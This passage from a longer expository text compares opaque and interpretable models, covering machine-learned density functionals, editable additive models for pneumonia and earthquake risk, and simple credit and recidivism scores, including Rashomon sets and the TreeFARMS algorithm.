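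The formula also shows why energies contain so little information about densities. At the lowest point the energy has fallen by Δκ². With a gap of 0.5 atomic units and a mixing of 0.02, this is

0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0002 atomic units ≈ 0.13 kcal/mol

which is well below the usual error of even a good functional. Halving the mixing halves the error in the density but cuts this small energy to a quarter.

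Chen and colleagues refitted the 59 coefficients of MN15 to 1,500 reaction energies while keeping the average predicted density error for 98 molecules below a set limit. They also limited the differences between neighbouring coefficients to keep the functional smooth. They then added the D4 correction and called the result DCH-D4.

The table compares it with three other hybrids. The energy column gives the *normalized error ratio* on 19 data sets that Chen and colleagues kept out of the fit. This ratio is a functional's error divided by a typical error of the leading hybrids, so values below 1 are better than typical. The density columns give the average squared deviation from accurate densities, first for 145 chemical species not used in the density constraint and then for the 70 of them whose energy data were also kept out of the fit.

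| Functional | Energy error ratio | Density error, 145 species | Density error, 70 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCH-D4 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.87 |
| ωB97M-V | 0.98 | 1.35 | 2.10 |
| CF22D | 1.09 | 8.07 | 6.31 |
| MN15 | 1.76 | 26.05 | 16.09 |

DCH-D4's density error is 22 times lower than MN15's on all 145 species and about nine times lower on the stricter set of 70. Its errors for dipole moments and responses to electric fields, which were not used in the fit, were 14% lower than MN15's. Nobody could find the density fault by reading the coefficients, but the developers removed it by specifying the property they wanted and refitting the same formula.

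The comparison with MN15 does not isolate the effect of the density constraint, because MN15 and DCH-D4 were fitted to different energies. CF22D is a somewhat better comparison because it has the same form as DCH-D4 and the same kind of smoothness limit, but was fitted to 6,572 energies without a density constraint. Its density error is nearly seven times DCH-D4's, so smoothness and more energy data did not fix the densities.

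But ωB97M-V, a 2016 functional with only 12 linear coefficients, comes close to DCH-D4 in every column. Its developers apparently avoided most of the problem by choosing a few terms carefully. The density constraint made a very flexible formula perform about as well as an existing one with fewer coefficients.

When Chen and colleagues tightened the constraint by halving the permitted density error, the actual density error on the 98 molecules fell from 0.173 to 0.075 and dipole moments improved. But the error on the training energies rose by 9%, so some of the earlier energy accuracy had depended on wrong densities.

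### The same networks with and without densities

Chen and colleagues trained small neural networks, each with about 2,300 parameters, to add a correction to PBE or SCAN. The training energies were only four atomization energies and two ionization energies. They trained each network once on the energies alone and once with added terms comparing its predicted densities with accurate ones for 11 atoms, ions and two-atom molecules. They then tested the networks on the atomization energies of 103 molecules and the densities of 98.

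| Functional | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Density error |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE with network, energies only | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE with network, energies and densities | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN with network, energies only | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN with network, energies and densities | 3.3 | 0.29 |

Training on energies alone almost doubled SCAN's energy error. Chen and colleagues suggest that training reduced the network's error on the fixed orbitals it used, but that part of this gain vanished once the functional determined its own density. Adding the density terms cut the energy error by more than half. The reduction was greatest for molecules with kinds of bonds absent from the training data, where the error fell from 9.1 to 2.5 kcal/mol.

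This is good evidence that the density terms help a fitted model transfer to new molecules, but how much they help probably depends on how little data there is. Six energies are far too few to determine 2,300 parameters, while each density supplies a value at every point in space. A network trained on many thousands of energies would benefit less.

### Putting exact constraints into a fitted functional

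Liang and Head-Gordon (2026), in *COACH*, made a fitted functional satisfy more of the 17 exact constraints that SCAN satisfies. They started from the form of ωB97M-V, which fully satisfies four of them. Their functional, COACH, fully satisfies seven and partly satisfies another five.

Several of the new properties came from SCAN. Liang and Head-Gordon adopted SCAN's correction for densities stretched or squeezed in only one direction, and they used its correlation formula for slowly varying densities as a base. Another factor makes the correlation energy vanish for a single electron. These parts have known roles, and they gave their properties to a formula whose other parts were fitted. This supports premise 3, though the change had side effects. The parent functional always gives a negative exchange energy, as it should, while COACH meets this constraint only in part. COACH also lacks the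 second-order gradient expansion for correlation, one of the constraints that the designers of r²SCAN restored.

Liang and Head-Gordon looked for constraints they could add without making chemical predictions worse. These constraints left 289 possible coefficients adjustable. A search program chose 73 of them and set their values to minimize the energy error, subject to numerical limits on the functional's behaviour. One of these limits addressed the fault that had made SCAN hard to use. For a selection of sensitive cases, the energy could change by at most 0.015 kcal/mol between a fine grid and a much finer one.

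The limit worked well for energies. On a coarser grid, only seven reaction energies in a large database changed by more than 0.5 kcal/mol. But on that grid, 115 of 275 vibrational frequencies of molecular pairs shifted by more than 10 cm⁻¹, and a few by more than 100. The limit applied only to energies, while frequencies depend on how the energy curves as atoms move.

COACH's average error ratio was 0.93, compared with 1.07 for ωB97M-V. Nearly all the data behind these averages were used to fit COACH or choose its form, so Liang and Head-Gordon also ran ten comparisons on later data sets. COACH had a lower error than the best rival hybrid in seven comparisons and a slightly higher error in the other three, although most of the rival figures came from other studies with different software settings. The constraints' contribution is unclear because COACH also has six times as many linear coefficients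 as its parent. Liang and Head-Gordon say that satisfying more constraints does not guarantee better accuracy, and they expect it to help mainly on systems unlike those in the database.

### Teaching a constraint by example: DM21

A developer who cannot easily build a constraint into a formula can instead put examples of it into the training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this in 2021 with DM21, a functional that uses a neural network to combine its ingredients, including exact exchange.

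DM21's developers wanted it to handle fractions of an electron correctly. When the two nuclei of the ion H₂⁺ are far apart, its single electron can be at one nucleus or shared equally between them, and the energy should be the same either way. Common functionals give the shared arrangement too low an energy, which is another form of the stretched-bond problem. DM21's training data therefore included 1,074 energies of systems with fractional charges or spins, along with 1,161 ordinary energies and 931 sets of orbitals. DM21 was much more accurate than common functionals on a benchmark of stretched and broken bonds. Trained without the fractional examples, the network was much worse on that benchmark but slightly better on two collections of ordinary chemistry.

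In *Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals"* (2022), Gerasimov, Losev and colleagues, including Medvedev and Bushmarinov from the 2017 density study, doubted that the network had learned the general rule. They pointed out that the benchmark consists of two-atom systems, such as H₂ and N₂, with the atoms at increasing distances from each other. At large distances, each system is almost the same as a pair of the fractional atoms from the training data. They estimated that about half of the benchmark overlaps with the training set in this way, so a network that had only memorized the examples would also do well.

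Gerasimov and colleagues also questioned a test on a chain of hydrogen atoms, in which DM21 had given a symmetrical solution, as intended. They could not get DM21 to converge on a chain of 24 atoms. The version without fractional examples also gave a symmetrical solution, but they found another solution that was 44.4 kcal/mol lower in energy. The symmetrical result for DM21 might therefore also be a false minimum.

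DM21's developers rejected the analysis in *Response to Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals"* (2022), calling its points either incorrect or irrelevant to their main conclusions. Settling the matter would require the test Gerasimov and colleagues asked for, on fractional systems that do not resemble the training examples. An algebraic proof like the one for r²SCAN's uniform-gas limit would prevent this kind of dispute.

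The critics did not object to the method itself. They noted that adding the uniform electron gas to the training data had made another version of the network much more accurate on all three groups of tests. So training on examples of a constraint can improve a network, even if nobody can show that the network obeys the constraint everywhere.

### Skala and the effect of more data

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, went furthest in replacing formulas with data. Their functional, Skala, developed mostly at Microsoft Research, has 385,217 parameters. They trained version 1.1 on about 400,000 accurate energy differences, most of which they calculated for the purpose.

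The network does not start from nothing, because its designers built in a few constraints. Skala calculates the energy as

E_xc = −C ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with the two directions of spin, C is a known number, and f is the network's output, which the designers confine between fixed limits. Whatever the weights are, the energy therefore cannot fall below a fixed multiple of the integral. This secures an exact constraint called the Lieb-Oxford bound. The formula also controls what happens if someone shrinks the density by a factor λ in every direction. The density becomes λ³ times as large, its 4/3 power λ⁴ times as large, and the volume λ³ times smaller, so the integral grows by exactly λ. The energy cannot grow faster than that. These are properties by construction, like those of the never-falling networks described earlier.

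Skala had an error of 2.8 kcal/mol on the collection of 55 test sets, compared with 7.5 for r²SCAN with D4. The best hybrid that Luise and colleagues compared, ωB97M-V, had an error of 3.2, and Skala does not need the computationally demanding exact exchange. Skala came first on 32 of the 55 sets. These are the developers' own results, but they had removed from the training data every molecule with more than two atoms that also appeared in the collection.

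One of the 55 sets contains the artificial molecules with unusual bonding on which r²SCAN had beaten five fitted functionals, with an error of 14.6 kcal/mol. Skala's error on them was 2.6 kcal/mol. Its training data included other artificial molecules of this kind, so the result shows that enough suitable data can make up for constraints that developers left out, but not that Skala transfers to unfamiliar chemistry.

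Luise and colleagues also tested something close to the rival claim that more examples can repair a weakness. Trained on basic properties such as atomization energies, Skala was about as accurate as simple functionals like PBE. Adding data on reactions and their energy barriers helped a little, and adding data on weak interactions and the different shapes one molecule can take reduced the error further. The researchers trained five networks from different random starting points at each stage, and the results became more consistent across networks as they added data.

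More data alone was not enough, though. Luise and colleagues gave Skala a component that passes information between distant points in a molecule, because physicists know that the exact functional depends on the density at distant points. When they removed this component and trained on all the data, the error roughly doubled. Skala is still weak on problems that neither its design nor its data addressed. On a set of four systems that tests for the fractional-electron error, its error was 12.7 kcal/mol, compared with 8.7 for the hybrid M06-2X.

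Skala's densities seem to be good, although its training objective contained only energies. Luise and colleagues knew that errors could cancel. They first trained the network on fixed densities from an older functional, then briefly on the densities Skala itself produced. Throughout this second stage, they checked its dipole moments against accurate values for 151 structures. Dipole moments and energies improved together, and Skala ended with smaller dipole errors than all seven functionals in the comparison, including ωB97M-V.

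They also found that Skala had learned a constraint that nobody had imposed. The part of the correlation energy that comes from the electrons' extra motion should be positive. A version trained only on atomization energies mostly violated this constraint, while the version trained on all the data satisfied it for each of the several atoms they tried. This agrees with Pederson and Burke's observation that fitted functionals often satisfy conditions on realistic densities. But a user who needs the constraint to hold for an unfamiliar molecule would still have to check it.

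### What the linear form guarantees

Unlike with the neural functionals, standard mathematical conditions can confirm that a set of coefficients for DCH-D4 gives the lowest squared error possible within the limits on density and smoothness. This is because MN15's formula is a weighted sum, so each calculated energy and each predicted change in density varies in proportion to the coefficients. The squared error is therefore a convex function of the coefficients, and the limits define a convex region. When a tighter density limit raised the energy error by 9%, Chen and colleagues could be sure that the increase came from the formula, the data and the limits. With a neural network, they would also have had to consider that training might have stopped at a poor solution.

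This guarantee requires the formula to be mathematically simple, but nobody has to understand its 59 coefficients. It applies only to energies calculated on fixed orbitals, which Chen and colleagues updated once between two fits. The density limit is an average over 98 molecules, so the functional could still give a bad density for a new molecule. Skala's lower bound on the energy, by contrast, holds for every molecule, because it follows from the form of the functional and does not depend on the training data.

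These cases weaken the step from premise 1 to premise 4. Developers gave opaque functionals better densities, smoother behaviour on grids and several exact constraints without knowing what the individual parameters did. But they had to know which property was missing and how to express it as a formula, a limit or a set of examples. This took a long time for densities. Medvedev and colleagues date the decline in density accuracy to the early 2000s, but they published their measurements only in 2017, and the refit of MN15 followed nine years later.

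## Editing a pneumonia risk model by hand

Hospital records show what happened to patients under the care they received, but not what would have happened without it. The records therefore can't be used to check the effects of treatment in the way that developers of density functionals can check their results against accurate reference values. For this reason, a model of pneumonia deaths had a dangerous fault, which has become the standard example of a fault that people could repair because they could read the model.

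### Why the neural network stayed out of the clinic

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount how the fault came to light. In the mid-1990s, a large project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.)

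The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

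The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew they could remove it by training without asthmatic patients, dropping the asthma input, or relabeling the asthmatic patients in the data as having died. But they worried that the networks had other faults they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. So they went ahead with logistic regression, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

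The researchers could therefore have repaired the known fault in either kind of model. They accepted lower accuracy so that they could look for other faults.

### Fitting the terms

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with an additive model that also has terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = ω₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, explain how the current version of this model, the explainable boosting machine, is built up:

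1. The algorithm starts with a constant, the log odds of the outcome in the training data. With the pneumonia death rate of 10.86%, this is ln(0.1086/0.8914) ≈ −2.11.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using a single input such as age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model.
3. It does the same with the next input, and keeps cycling through all the inputs, often thousands of times. The trees for age add up to a step function, which is the age curve.
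4. It tries a tree on every pair of inputs, keeps the pairs that reduce the remaining error most, and fits those in the same way.
5. It shifts each term so that its average over the training data is zero, and adds the difference to the constant. Otherwise one could raise one curve by 1 and lower another by 1 without changing any prediction.

The dataset had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

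| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pair terms | 0.858 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many small models into one that is too complicated to read, and both did slightly worse than the additive models. The table has no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. So the readable models lost little or no accuracy here. AUC did fall by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues replaced the measured values with ranges that medical experts had drawn up by hand for the original project.

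### Reading the curves and changing one

A user sees each single-input term as a graph and each pair term as a heat map. The terms add points to a patient's risk score or subtract them, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The age curve is flat at −0.27 points up to about age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86.

The asthma term was negative, as expected. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which nobody in the 1990s project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more intensive treatment. This is good evidence for premise 2, because people found likely faults that they had not been looking for.

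Readable curves can also reveal faults in the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found a sharp drop in risk in intensive-care data when the measure of lung function was exactly 332. Staff usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. A smoother type of additive model, just as readable, could not represent the drop, so its curve did not show the fault and it underestimated the risk of nearby patients. Filling gaps this way may also explain the dip near 330 that Zhong and colleagues found, although their bin contained very few patients.

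To see what an edit does, take an 86-year-old with asthma whose other terms cancel out. Caruana and colleagues show the asthma term only as a graph, so −0.30 is an illustrative value here, and the constant is the −2.11 calculated above. The patient's score is

−2.11 + 0.35 − 0.30 = −2.06

and the predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^2.06) = 11.3%. With the asthma term set to zero, the score becomes

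−2.11 + 0.35 + 0 = −1.76

and the risk rises to 14.7%. No other term has changed. The asthma term averaged zero over all patients, so removing it leaves the average score where it was.

However, a score of zero means that asthma has no effect on the predicted risk, while the real risk for an untreated asthmatic patient is higher. A physician could set the term to +0.30, which would raise this patient's predicted risk to 18.8%, but neither the hospital records nor the test data can show whether that value is right, because the asthmatic patients in both received intensive care. A readable model shows which number to change, but somebody has to get the new value from outside the data.

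Reading every term also becomes impractical in large models. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and was as accurate as LogitBoost. They accept that experts cannot examine so many terms carefully, and suggest sorting them by importance or looking at the ones that matter most for a particular patient. If the terms are sorted by importance, a harmful rule about a small group could easily be far down the list.

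### What people do with an editor

Wang and colleagues worked with a physician and used their tool, GAM Changer, to edit a model trained on the same pneumonia data. They deleted the effect of asthma and changed the age curve in two places. Predicted risk had dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, so they held it at the level of slightly younger patients. They also replaced a sudden jump between ages 86 and 87 with a gradual rise from age 81.

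The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. It turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004. Such a small change is weak evidence about whether the edit was wise. Wang and colleagues regard accuracy on old data as secondary, and planned to track how their edited sepsis model performed in a large hospital.

Some edits depended on which kind of mistake the physician thought was worse. In the sepsis model, the physician raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings, even though many of these were probably measurement errors, because missing sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that they might do the opposite for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

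They also watched seven data scientists use the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven had seen implausible patterns in their own models at work, and most already dealt with them in other ways, such as removing inputs or refitting until the curves looked right. But they disagreed about what to change. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five participants found this reasonable, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five still raised the prediction for applicants with the least debt, and one explained that a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant thought retraining a model was more "objective" than editing it by hand. One warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

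Later work has extended hand editing to other models and fields. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes an editor for readable rules and a study in which 14 people tried to write an accurate rule that they agreed with. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), researchers edited two of the three main curves in a model that finds overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that rise above severe thunderstorms, in satellite images. An odd spike at low values in the brightness curve helped them find the right part of the model to examine. They first blamed shadows for the spike, but found a different cause when they checked an image.

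### An edit that made predictions worse

Hsiao and colleagues measured the effect of a much larger edit to their model, which predicts where an earthquake will cause lateral spreading, in which wet ground loses strength and slides sideways. They used 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and five inputs, including groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river.

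Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the model lowered the risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 training sites had water this shallow, and only two of them had spread. Hsiao and colleagues replaced the groundwater and shaking curves with smooth curves that move in the expected direction, and the river curve with a single step. The pair terms contained similar errors, so the researchers built new ones from the corrected curves and used them wherever the old ones differed too much. In the term for groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the cells. Correcting only the single-input curves would have left much of the fault in place, so pair terms weaken premise 3.

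Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site close to a river, the ground had shaken hard without spreading. There, the edit changed the contribution of the term for river distance and shaking from −3.7 to +3.2, which turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model had been right for the wrong reason. The inputs did not include soil type, so the model may have used shaking and river distance to make up for its absence.

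This defence is weaker than the one for the asthma edit. Intensive care protects asthmatic patients only while they receive it, and using the model could lead doctors to withhold it. By contrast, the soil at a site does not depend on a model's predictions, so an indirect clue to soil type remains useful, at least in Christchurch. The edited model might do better in a city where soil and groundwater are related differently, but Hsiao and colleagues tested it only on the same earthquake.

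They also found the wrong pattern for shaking in two opaque models by using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction by analysing inputs and outputs. A person can therefore find such a fault in a model they can't read, but SHAP offers no way to correct it. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, for instance under a constraint that the prediction never falls as shaking increases. XGBoost, one of the two opaque models, had an AUC of 0.92, so its owner would start from higher accuracy.

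### Effects that move between terms

The terms are also less separable when inputs are correlated. Suppose every asthmatic patient wheezes and nobody else does. The three models below then make identical predictions, but deleting the asthma term has a different effect in each.

| Asthma term | Wheezing term | Rise in an asthmatic patient's score after deleting the asthma term |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
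| −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.30 | 0 |

Correlations in real data are weaker, but the pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are correlated with asthma. Any part of the asthma effect that the algorithm had assigned to those terms would remain after the edit.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general form of the problem. If a function h₁ of one input is nearly equal to a function h₂ of another, then for any number Δ

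f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + Δh₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δh₂(x₂)]

Statisticians call this *concurvity*. The data can hardly distinguish between different values of Δ, although each gives a different pair of curves.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depended directly on three inputs, and a fourth input was closely related to one of the three. Models given the correct three inputs had an average error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with the related input raised the error to 0.539. Random noise alone accounted for about 0.5 in both cases. The models with the related input were almost as accurate, and they showed a clear curve for an input that had no direct effect on the outcome.

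Chang and colleagues saw the same thing in records of criminal defendants. Two additive models differed by only 0.5% in overall loss, but one showed an effect of race and the other, whose algorithm favours a few strong inputs, showed almost none. Someone who read only the second model might conclude that the data contained no racial bias, even though other inputs could reflect that bias.

Dropping an input and refitting is a poor way to remove its effect, because the other curves can absorb it. It can also make predictions worse for small groups. When Chang and colleagues removed race from a model of income and refitted it, loss rose by 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. Editing the finished model keeps the other curves fixed, but it doesn't remove any of the input's effect that they already contain.

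Practitioners have partial remedies. GAM Changer lists characteristics associated with the affected cases, so the editor can see where else to look. The standard boosting machine takes the inputs in turn, so it tends to spread an effect over all the relevant terms, and Chang and colleagues recommend it for uncovering bias. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes penalizing correlated terms during training. But Zhang and colleagues point out that if two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model choose one of them arbitrarily. In another of their tests, the penalized curves were less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly. They think the best compromise at present is to let experts choose among several equally accurate models.

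### Do people notice the faults?

The people who found these faults had studied the models closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation, in which laypeople recruited online used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

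The table shows whether people who saw the weights corrected the price of this apartment less than people who didn't. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing the weights had no effect.

| Experiment | Participants | Setup | Less correction with visible weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | yes (p < 0.001) |
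| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | no guessing of the model's output | yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | message that the apartment is unusual | no difference (p = 0.996) |

Visible weights made people worse at correcting the mistake in three of the five comparisons and never made them better. The main exception was the third experiment, where participants had already studied each apartment and written down a price, so they were probably more likely to have noticed the extra bathrooms. The warning in the fourth experiment had a similar effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until a user asks for them, flagging unusual cases, and having users make their own estimate first.

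The experiments covered one simple model and no expert users, and participants could correct a price but not the model. They therefore give little reason to doubt that a physician can find the fault in an asthma curve by examining it. The researchers themselves found a fault by reading their model. They saw its large weight on bathrooms, realized which apartments it would misprice, and designed the test around those apartments.

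## Choosing among equally accurate credit and recidivism scores

If many models fit the data about equally well, a modeller can pick one that already has the desired property instead of editing a finished model by hand. Credit scoring and the prediction of reoffending are good tests of this approach because simple scores in these fields have often been as accurate as complicated ones, and lenders and courts need more from a score than accuracy.

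### The 2018 credit challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the main consumer credit score in the United States, ran a public contest called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity lines of credit, each with 23 inputs. Entrants had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. For some inputs, FICO also required that the predicted risk only rise, or only fall, as the input increased.

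Accounts of the task differ. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that the organizers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), by a team that included Rudin, describes the task as presenting an explainable model. The team entered a readable model that needed no second model to explain it.

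*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. For each group, a small additive model calculates a probability of default. A second layer takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and converts it into a final probability.

To meet FICO's requirement, the model uses overlapping conditions. One input is an "external risk estimate", where a higher value means a safer borrower:

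| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| below 64 | +0.782 |
| below 71 | +0.748 |
| below 76 | +0.595 |
| below 81 | +0.768 |
| any recorded value | −1.094 |

An applicant with a value of 33 meets every condition and gets 1.799 points. At 73, only the last three apply, which gives 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269, and at 85 the total is −1.094. As the value rises, conditions can only stop applying, and training keeps the first four point values at zero or above, so the risk can never go up. The weights in the second layer can't be negative either, so the final probability can't go up. The guarantee doesn't cover missing values, which have their own points.

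Chen and colleagues compared the additive model with other models in ten rounds, each time training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. They tested the other models both on the original inputs and on inputs binned the same way as for the additive model.

| Model | Meets the requirement? | Accuracy, binned inputs | Accuracy, original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | yes | 73.8% | – |
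| Single-layer additive model | yes | 73.6% | – |
| XGBoost | no | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-layer neural network | no | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Logistic regression | no | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Random forest | no | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The top five models are practically tied, since accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets. Binning the inputs improved XGBoost by more than the difference between XGBoost and the best additive model. The team designed the bins for its interpretable model, but they also improved black-box models.

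An even simpler model won first place with the highest score in FICO's own evaluation. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that IBM's entry had two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model. FICO had shown data scientists each model's explanations without its predictions and asked them to guess the predictions. The accuracy of their guesses counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. This tests whether people can follow a model, but not whether they can repair it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model ranks applicants by risk. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the algorithm IBM had used was much worse at this than the two-layer model, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.81.

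### Short rules and whole-number scores

COMPAS is a proprietary score that courts in the United States use in bail and parole decisions. It rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who

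- is male and 18 to 20 years old,
- is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), lists of this kind were 66.5% accurate on average, and COMPAS was 66.0% accurate when the researchers counted medium and high scores as predictions of an arrest. Both wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black people than for white people. Anyone can check that the list above doesn't use a banned input such as race, but leaving out race doesn't make its errors equal across groups.

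COMPAS is also an awkward comparison for this argument because it is secret but perhaps not opaque in the sense used here. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. Her more relevant evidence is that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well across many types of crime.

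A short list of inputs leaves fewer chances for typing errors, which Rudin points out people make when they enter data for COMPAS. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries, it is about 3%.

Another readable format is a *scoring system*, which adds up small whole numbers of points. Rudin shows one with five conditions about age and past arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. The RiskSLIM algorithm chose both the conditions and the points.

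### Why a simple model might be among the best

When many different models fit the same data about equally well, statisticians speak of the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, the *Rashomon set* contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(f*) }

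Here L is the loss and f* is the model with the lowest loss. With ε = 0.05, the set contains every model whose loss is at most 5% higher than that of f*.

Rudin uses this idea to explain why readable models so often match opaque ones. Limited data can't single out one model, so many quite different models come close to the best. If this set of near-best models is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simpler model can approximate well, so a simple model is probably in the set too. As indirect evidence that such sets are large, she notes that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

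The argument assumes that the class of models is broad enough to include simple ones and that the accurate models differ in ways that make a simple one likely to be among them. A million accurate models could all share one complicated ingredient, and then none would be simple. The number of accurate models can also mislead, because even large Rashomon sets contain only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the models in their class, according to a finding cited in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). Rudin herself presents the argument as a theory and says that simple models may be hard to find even where they exist.

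### Listing every good tree

For small decision trees, nobody has to rely on "probably". Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds the entire set. It scores each tree by

objective = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and λ is a penalty that favours small trees. Ten yes-or-no inputs and four levels of questions already allow more than 10¹⁸ trees, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without looking at them:

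1. It finds the best tree and multiplies its objective by 1 + ε to get a threshold.
2. It builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the objective on the assumption that the unfinished parts will make no mistakes.
3. If even this optimistic value exceeds the threshold, it discards the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it.
4. It stores the remaining trees compactly, by grouping trees and subtrees that have the same objective.

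Suppose λ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.275. An unfinished tree has three leaves, and its finished leaves already misclassify 25% of cases. However the tree is completed, its objective will be at least 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28, so it can't be in the set. The algorithm tightens this bound by using cases with identical inputs but different outcomes, because no tree can classify all of them correctly.

With a tolerance of 10%, TreeFARMS took about 3 seconds on the COMPAS data, 46 seconds on a standard test problem and 270 seconds on a survey about coupons for bars. On the test problem it found about 10⁸ trees, while a method that samples trees at random according to how well they fit found 488 different ones in the same time. But the sets can become too large to store. With a smaller penalty on leaves and a tolerance of 15%, the COMPAS data have about 10¹² good trees.

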